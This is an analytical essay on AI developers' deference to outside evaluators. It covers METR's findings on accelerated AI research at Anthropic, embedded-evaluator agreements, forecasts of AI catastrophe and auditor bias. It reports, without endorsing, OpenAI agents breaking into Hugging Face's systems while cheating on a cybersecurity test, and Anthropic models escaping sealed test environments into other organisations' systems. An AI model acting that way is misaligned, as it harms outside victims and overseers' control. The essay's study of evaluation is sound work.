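In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. METR examined the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29 and published its findings on November 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's evidence about the index was therefore compatible both with Anthropic's August report and with a speed-up well over the company's threshold of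 2.

Much of this depended on models that outsiders couldn't see. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the system card (the technical document released with a model) for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models whose training finished between July and October.

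Anthropic's estimate had been closer to METR's result than outsiders' expectations were. thezvi notes in the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to run only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. If Anthropic had deferred to these outsiders in the summer, it would have replaced a reasonable estimate with a worse one. By November METR deserved a good deal of deference, but only because it had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's evidence.

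METR also contributed information that Anthropic's data didn't contain. In informal polls, employees using the newest internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual speed differs from company-wide speed. It estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but was very unsure of that number. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

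Other outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks the test scores could reflect a one-off jump from an unusually large training run. Allowing for that gives a speed-up of about 1.4 times. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic left unredacted. He may be right, but readers who haven't seen the rest of the analysis have to trust him and METR on this.

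Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models. METR thinks this could mean that Anthropic was catching up or that its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests. No one can tell which explanation is correct from Anthropic's records alone.

According to thezvi, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, gave a research speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR's findings support the claim that research has accelerated, but they don't establish a minimum of 1.5, since METR's overall range starts at 1.3. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic has since stated in its stock-market filing that it has crossed its own threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expects from its next models.

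### When AI agents left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, for which they needed OpenAI's records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave them two days on site, later extended to six. There was too much material for three people to read, so they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt, one of the three, said that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

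Access to records is therefore not enough to give an estimate more weight. An evaluator who has read 5% of the logs has a sample, and the developer may not have read the other 95% either. To compare the evidence behind two estimates, the developer should ask what each side has analysed as well as what it had access to.

Victims of such incidents may have evidence that the developer and its evaluators lack. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions that OpenAI's later admissions included an attack on an Australian government website. A website's owner can look for traces of an intrusion in its logs, but only the developer has full records of what its agent was doing beforehand. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI and alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. An outsider will need both the company's records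 and the victims' to find out how many of these were serious.

Evaluators can also make mistakes that create risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of their tests. It blamed the combination of the test setup and the models' increased capabilities. Some of these tests deliberately use weaker safeguards than the public versions have. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes similar cases at Anthropic, whose models got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into other organisations' real systems. The incidents revealed something important about the models, but they also mean that a developer shouldn't assume an outside test is more reliable than its own just because it is independent.

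Having more evidence doesn't always make a developer less worried than outsiders. OpenAI itself rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. The company can test a model for months before outsiders know it exists, so it will often be the first to have reason for alarm.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. By late November, Anthropic had come closer to doing so.

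Six METR employees now have desks and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic withholds the designs because it worries about leaks from evaluators who may also work for other companies, though Clubic reports that Anthropic may share them when the stakes justify it. The company can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material. This arrangement is separate from METR's 11-week study of research speed.

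Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, which made the virology test, is reviewing the August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, will also evaluate models, but Accenture already has a commercial partnership with Anthropic.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

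| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; restrictions on using what staff tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results about internal-only models |
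| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful behaviour, and alignment tests check whether it behaves as its developer intends.)

An employee could see more than this. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that they can mostly speak only with staff OpenAI has approved (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She argues that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other people. thezvi points out that none of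 the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Staff may be reluctant to talk even when the rules allow it. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its policies on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear for their jobs will probably tell evaluators less.

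Apollo can't publish something it learned from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Rules like this matter a lot to the public and to other developers who might want to rely on Apollo's work. They matter less to whether OpenAI should defer, because Apollo can still tell OpenAI privately what it thinks. Limits on what evaluators can see are a bigger problem for OpenAI because they make the estimate worse.

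METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to Level 2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose. METR has broad access, but at Level 3 it would see every model in full and examine whatever it chose. On a few questions, OpenAI's evaluators will see much more than Level 1 requires, but they will lack the wide view of the company that Level 2 is supposed to provide.

### Who knows more about each risk

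The premise that outsiders have more relevant evidence is weakest for the risk that a company's own AI agents escape its control. The evidence is in training records, internal logs and conversations among staff, and an outsider with remote access to a finished model has almost none of it. Evaluators embedded in the company can narrow this gap. If they study most of what the developer has and also draw on their work at other companies, they may have better evidence than the developer, at least until it trains its next model.

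The same is true of automated AI research. Before METR saw Anthropic's data, the outside estimates were worse than the company's. Afterwards, METR based its estimate on most of Anthropic's relevant evidence and read the staff surveys more sceptically than Anthropic did.

The premise can hold for security flaws in a specific product, even when the developer knows more about the product overall, as CAISI showed. A working attack is strong evidence of a flaw, and the developer can usually check it by repeating it. If an institute demonstrates one, the developer should believe the flaw exists, whatever its own tests found.

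Misuse by terrorists or hostile governments is different, because no side has enough evidence alone. Suppose a developer and a national institute are each estimating the chance that releasing a model leads to a mass-casualty attack within a year. Each row below assumes that the answer to the row above it was yes:

| Question | Developer's estimate | Institute's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Will a capable group attempt an attack with the model? | 2% to 50% | 20% |
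| Could the model give the group the help it lacks? | 50% | 50% |
| Will the safeguards fail to stop the group? | 10% | 5% to 50% |
| Will society's defences fail to prevent mass deaths? | 10% to 50% | 25% |
| All four | 0.01% to 1.25% | 0.125% to 1.25% |

The institute's range is much narrower, so by the argument from weight the developer should adopt it. But if the developer has promised not to launch above 1%, neither range tells it what to do. By combining the developer's figure for the safeguards with the institute's figures for the attackers and the defences, they get

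0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.25%

which is well below the limit. With other numbers, pooling could just as easily show that the developer should wait. The calculation is only as good as the four estimates, and the one for society's defences may be little more than a guess by both sides.

Estimating the risk of model theft also requires pooled evidence, because a government may know which foreign hackers are targeting AI companies while the developer knows where its own security is weak. Even a company with perfect knowledge of its own systems would have only part of the evidence needed to estimate the total risk from all developers. An evaluator with deep access to every major developer could make a much better estimate, but METR's pilot covered only four companies over one month, and only the agents that those companies use internally.

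## Estimates of catastrophe from forecasters and expert surveys

No evaluator has deep access to every developer, so outside estimates of the total risk from AI have to come from forecasters and surveys of experts. These sources disagree too much for a developer to defer to all of them. In one tournament, AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 about eight times as high as skilled forecasters did.

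### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitical events over short periods. The others were experts on AI and other threats. Participants worked in teams, tried to persuade each other and could win prizes for well-argued reasons. Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives their median forecasts about AI:

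| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| The same, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament counted the last two rows as extinction. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions, and they disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, according to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology. Forecasting ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figures predate most of the recent progress.

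The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for questions about the years after 2030 it rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The hope is that careful people will tend towards the truth, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth yourself. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, and within both groups the people with high scores gave lower risks. This is only limited evidence that the lower estimates are better, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts.

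The experts' knowledge may also have given them less of an advantage than the word "expert" suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, who thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he dealt with. It also notes that the two groups mostly agreed on subjects with plenty of past data, such as global warming, but disagreed about events that had never happened.

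### Eight weeks of argument

In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why the groups disagreed, and published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 AI experts who were worried about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement suggested the worried experts. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about the chance that AI would cause extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100.

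The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said this was because AI risk had begun to get more attention from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between their estimates.

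Participants also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities to act on their own. The answer should narrow the gap between the estimates of a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Developers and institutes could therefore agree completely about METR's results and still disagree about the risk of catastrophe.

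Much of the disagreement was about how the world works. Sceptics started by assuming that it usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the history of other species, including the large mammals that humans wiped out when they arrived on most continents, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The median estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of very bad outcomes.

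*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar division among 111 AI experts. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control, and others as an agent that people may not be able to control. Among all the experts, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea from AI safety that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. This is a reason to ask what a sceptical expert has read before deferring to them, but it is only weak evidence that the worried experts are right, because people who already worry about a danger have more reason to read about it. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

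### Later estimates and their thresholds

Two newer sources give much higher figures, mostly because they count smaller disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and the public every month or so through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's results from May and June 2026.

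| Source | What counts as a catastrophe | By | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society | 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| 2026 panel, experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from one event | 2050 | 62% |
| 2026 panel, experts, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2050 | 1% |
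| 2026 panel, experts, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2050 | 5% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | The same | 2050 | 5% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | The same | 2050 | 0.73% |

Ten per cent of the world's population is more than 800 million people, so the tournament's threshold is over 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. The Delphi study also counts a loss of $100 billion with no deaths, which is about five times the cybercrime losses the FBI recorded in 2025. A loss that size would be terrible, but most people wouldn't call it the end of civilisation. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have focused on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. They describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, and don't claim that disasters will happen that often.

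The Delphi study reports averages, while the others report medians, and this difference can matter as much as the threshold. In another survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median was 5%, but their average was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. A developer comparing one study's average with another's median could find a threefold difference between groups with identical opinions.

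In the 2026 panel, superforecasters thought the smaller disaster was more likely than experts did, with median estimates of 70% and 62% respectively. So superforecasters aren't more optimistic about AI in every respect. In 2022, they disagreed with the AI experts mainly about whether things could go badly enough to kill a large share of humanity.

### What a track record can show

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Four of these questions were about how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, experts had given the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.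 Experts had given that an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%.

An outcome is evidence in favour of whoever thought it more likely. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and for the other three tests the ratio was between about 2.2 and 3.5. Multiplying all four ratios gives 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But that counts the same surprise four times, since all four results happened because language models improved faster than people expected. The evidence therefore still favours the experts, but probably by closer to 3 or 4 to 1.

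Even this is evidence about who understands AI progress, and the risk also depends on other things. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that AI as capable as human workers would exist by 2070. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. Most of the difference between the groups remained when both made the same assumption about progress, falling from about ninefold to sixfold.

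On the questions resolved so far, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were too optimistic about green technology. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, so a developer should trust a group's median more than any one person's figure. The institute also found no consistent relationship between how accurate people had been so far and how likely they thought the long-term catastrophes were.

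Waiting longer won't do much to show which forecasters are right about the rarest events. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.9999% chance of surviving to 2031, and the AI experts gave it 99.98%. Both groups thought survival almost equally probable, so if it happens, we will learn almost nothing about which group was right. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point with two imaginary forecasters. The first knows the true probability of every event, and the second does too but never gives a figure below 1%. The first would need roughly a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of scoring better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

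Later panels have continued to underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving only five of 15 problems. In spring 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the experts' median as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

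### Higher estimates inside the companies

People usually propose deference as a way to make developers more careful. It could easily do the opposite. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he thought there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade, as Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave extinction a 3% chance over a much longer period, and the superforecasters 0.38%. If Anthropic had shared Hubinger's view and then deferred to either group, it would have become much less worried. (Hubinger was giving a personal opinion, and Anthropic has not adopted it as an official estimate.)

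The same is true of forecasts about what AI will be able to do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning about.

Companies have evidence about AI progress that the panels lack, from their unreleased models and research records. But working at a developer gives no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a crisis, or of how hard it would be to kill everyone on Earth. Developers' estimates may also reflect a selection effect, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and then spend their days among colleagues who agree.

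A developer could use its own estimate of the speed of progress and the panel's estimate of what follows from it. Suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance of rapid progress and, to keep things simple, that the only alternative is slow progress. With the 2026 panel's medians, the chance that AI kills over 10% of people by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 1% = 4.2%

If the developer thought rapid progress had only a 20% chance, the estimate would be 1.8%. This method uses both sides' knowledge better than adopting either side's final figure. The estimate still covers the risk from every AI system in the world, so the developer would also need to know how much its own next launch adds to the total.

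### Why so many estimates are 10%

Hubinger's figure spread quickly and was sometimes misreported. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support it. Shendruk also describes it as a 10% chance by 2030, but Hubinger had said within a decade. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4%.

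International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in the same week, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, and that nobody knows how to estimate it. The figure was already in the news, so his agreement is weaker evidence than if he had arrived at 10% independently.

AI models give the same estimate. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their average answer was 10.2%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. AI researchers who had answered the same question varied much more, with 90% of their answers falling between 0% and 70%.

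Kauk concludes that the 241 models' answers are unlikely to be independent. The models learned from much of the same text, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The average of 241 independent answers would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, but if the errors of any two models had a correlation of 0.5, the average would be only about as accurate as that of two independent models. Newer models also gave more similar answers than older ones, which could reflect greater knowledge or training on more of the same estimates.

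More expensive models tended to give higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk treats price as a rough guide to ability and mentions that more capable models might understand their own abilities better, but the study can't show this.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's published medians also give future human forecasters an obvious starting point, especially if the rules reward them for predicting each other. Their forecasts could then converge even if nobody had learned anything about AI.

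### Can anyone estimate this?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no estimate of the probability of extinction from AI is reliable enough to guide government policy. They consider three ways to justify an estimate. The first is to count how often similar things have happened, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar enough has happened. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and future AI systems will behave. The third is personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that nobody can tell from track records whose judgement to trust.

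Narayanan and Kapoor also think that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection doesn't apply to a company that chooses to delay its own product, and they accept that forecasts may help companies. But their doubts about the evidence apply no matter who uses the estimates, and to low estimates as well as high ones. If 10% has no adequate basis, then 0.38% doesn't either, and a developer can't use it to show that its work is safe.

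Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a similar reply under the essay, a reader asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor examine only the reasons that forecasts might be too high because, in their view, the people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers.

The newsletter Planned Obsolescence published a more sympathetic reply in 2026. It compares science to a court, which excludes rumours even when they are true, because strict rules about evidence protect everyone from bad judgement. Meeting those rules takes time. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming that carbon dioxide from human activity would cause, 94 years before the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. There may not be that much time with AI. A randomised trial by METR suggested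 that AI tools from early 2025 made programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because participants dropped out or changed their tasks to avoid working without AI.

Planned Obsolescence still argues that scientists could agree on enough to justify serious technical standards, because they can now study thousands of examples of AI agents lying and cheating. That seems right for questions about what current systems do, but it's less clear that such examples can settle how likely a catastrophe is.

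### When the starting assumptions differ

At the end of the 2023 study, the sceptics put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%, or odds of about 1 to 832, and the worried group put it at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a typical sceptic would need to see evidence that is about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is if one isn't. Suppose that both groups see weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10, and agree on how to interpret it. The sceptic moves to 1.2% and the worried participant to 71%. Both have updated correctly, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70.

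Some evidence may not favour either side. One person might expect AI systems to become good at deceiving their developers, and another might expect companies and governments to catch problems in time. Models today are improving quickly and sometimes cheat, and developers often notice. Both people could have predicted this. If their theories predict it equally well, no amount of such evidence gives either person a reason to change their estimate.

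The dispute could still be settled, because people's starting assumptions depend on beliefs about economics, history and computing, many of which can be tested. People can also predict events that have never happened. The inhabitants of a planet that had never been hit by a meteor could work out what a huge one would do if they understood gravity. But people disagree about the equivalent principles for AI, such as whether training tends to produce systems that seek power. For now, a developer that defers to one group of forecasters also adopts that group's assumptions, often without having examined them.

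Sometimes it won't matter which group the developer chooses. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies, because both are far too high. But if a developer's limit for the risk of extinction by 2100 were 1%, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would be within it and the AI experts' 3% would not.

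## Commercial incentives and the independence of evaluators

A developer that can choose between two groups of forecasters may choose the group whose estimate lets it launch. Its staff may not notice that their wish to launch influenced the choice. Test results can also mislead, even when there are many of them, if the people who gathered, interpreted or reported them wanted a particular answer.

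This gives a developer a separate reason to defer, which can hold even when it knows more than the institute. Suppose, as before, that one model in ten is dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units and that withholding a safe one causes a loss of 5. The institute's test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, for an expected loss of 2.45 per model. The developer has a better test, which flags 95% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones and would cut the expected loss to 0.73. But its staff want to launch, so they explain away three in ten of the alarms, whether or not the model is really dangerous. The expected loss is then

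0.0335 × 100 + 0.0315 × 5 ≈ 3.51

The developer would do better to follow the institute, even though the institute's test is worse. If the developer's staff explained away fewer than about 19% of the alarms, the developer's own test would be the better guide. So deferring makes sense only if the outside evaluator is less biased than the developer by enough to make up for knowing less, and nobody seems to have measured how biased either side is about catastrophic risk.

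### Deception and motivated reasoning

The case for deference rests on motivated reasoning, in which people come to believe what suits them without realising it. This makes a company's own estimate of risk wrong, and it can happen even when the staff are completely honest. A company that deliberately misleads the public already knows what it is hiding, so deception gives it no reason to defer.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when deeply involved in their clients' interests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that bias can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and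 how they present it. Forensic scientists had to develop safeguards because expertise and good intentions didn't protect them from bias. An AI company's staff are probably more involved in their employer's interests than most auditors are in their clients', since their salaries, and often the value of their shares, depend on the products they assess.

### From choosing tests to publishing results

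According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers largely control which risks are assessed, who runs the tests, who pays for them, how the results are interpreted and which are made public. Developers' interest in launching can affect all of these decisions.

A developer can avoid bad news by not looking for it. For example, none of OpenAI's four outside projects checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. The omission may be innocent, because evaluators have limited time and can't check everything. Kalkar and colleagues also cite reports that developers have limited what evaluators could learn about their models and demanded results very quickly, both of which make it harder to reach a confident conclusion.

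Incentives can also affect when testing stops. Suppose a model fails a safety test, and the staff suspect a fault in the test, adjust something and run it again. This can be reasonable, because tests often have faults, but staff who rerun only the failures will often end up with a pass. With the institute's test, a single pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.4%. If the staff instead run the test up to five times, stop at the first pass and report only that pass, 67% of dangerous models will get a pass, assuming the attempts are independent, and so will nearly all safe ones. The chance of danger after a reported pass is then 7.0%, which is above the 4.8% at which the developer should withhold the model. If a model failed four times and then passed, someone who saw the whole record would put the chance at 99%.

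Staff can stop testing after a pass without doing harm if they report every attempt and count them all as evidence. They will find it harder to fool themselves if they write down before the test how many attempts they will make and what result would alarm them.

Borderline results probably leave the most room for wishful thinking. One possible case is the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research. METR considered the survey weak evidence. A company that wanted to launch might well find such a survey reassuring, but an honest mistake would look the same, so the case doesn't establish motivated reasoning. METR was more positive about another Anthropic report from that month. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

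Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This worry is legitimate, but those secrets can also matter for judging a model's risk, so a redaction made for an honest reason may also hide bad news. A developer can also rewrite a report after seeing the criticism. METR (2026) dealt with this by publishing separate reviews of the original and revised sabotage reports and recommending that readers use its review of the original. It did the same for the report on automated research.

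Developers sometimes disclose bad news. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic's August report contained a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that the company didn't have to disclose. But thezvi adds the condition that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst, which most readers can't check. A company may also benefit from sounding alarmed, because a model that seems dangerous also seems impressive.

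### Whether outsiders are less biased

An evaluator that takes a developer's money has a reason to please it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter saying that evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no other significant business with the developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported. Accenture would struggle to meet the first condition because it already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic.

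Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published a month later, said that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture has many other clients, so it may not depend on Anthropic's money, but it still has a valuable relationship to protect.

METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but it needs access to their models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may feel that future work or continued access depends on favourable findings. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. There are only a few leading developers, so an evaluator that loses access to one developer's models can't easily turn to another.

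Kalkar and colleagues also report that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' own staff. Evaluators who hope to work for a developer may be reluctant to embarrass it, and those who share friends and ideas with its staff can also share their mistakes. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Clubic reports that METR's team at Anthropic works separately from the rest of METR, including researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets, but it doesn't stop evaluators and Anthropic's staff from sharing assumptions about AI.

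Governments want their own AI companies to succeed. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would license evaluators through the Department of Commerce, whose job includes promoting American business. A national body could come under pressure to reassure people about domestic models and to find fault with foreign ones. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that protecting the licensing body from political changes may be wise, but they concede that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones.

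Safety organisations may be biased towards finding danger. Their staff and donors often got involved because they were worried about AI, and an evaluator that never found anything might have trouble raising money. Suppose this bias led the institute in the earlier example to treat a third of its clean results as alarms. Its expected loss would rise from 2.45 to 3.13, which is still lower than the biased developer's 3.51. Exaggerating the danger adds little to the expected loss here because withholding a safe model means a loss of only 5 units. If that loss were 20 units, the institute's expected loss would be 8.5 and the developer's 4.0.

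Biased people can still provide good evidence when they reach a conclusion they didn't want. If a safety organisation calls a model safe, or a developer's own staff say it is too dangerous to launch, motivated reasoning is less likely to explain their judgement. A developer can also defer only at the steps where its interests are most likely to bias the result. It could run the tests itself but let people who gain nothing from the launch set the pass mark and interpret borderline results.

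### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit. In the part of the scheme that the experiment covered, each factory chose and paid a private auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But factories reported paying only about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

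The experiment lasted two years and covered 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, Duflo and colleagues made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
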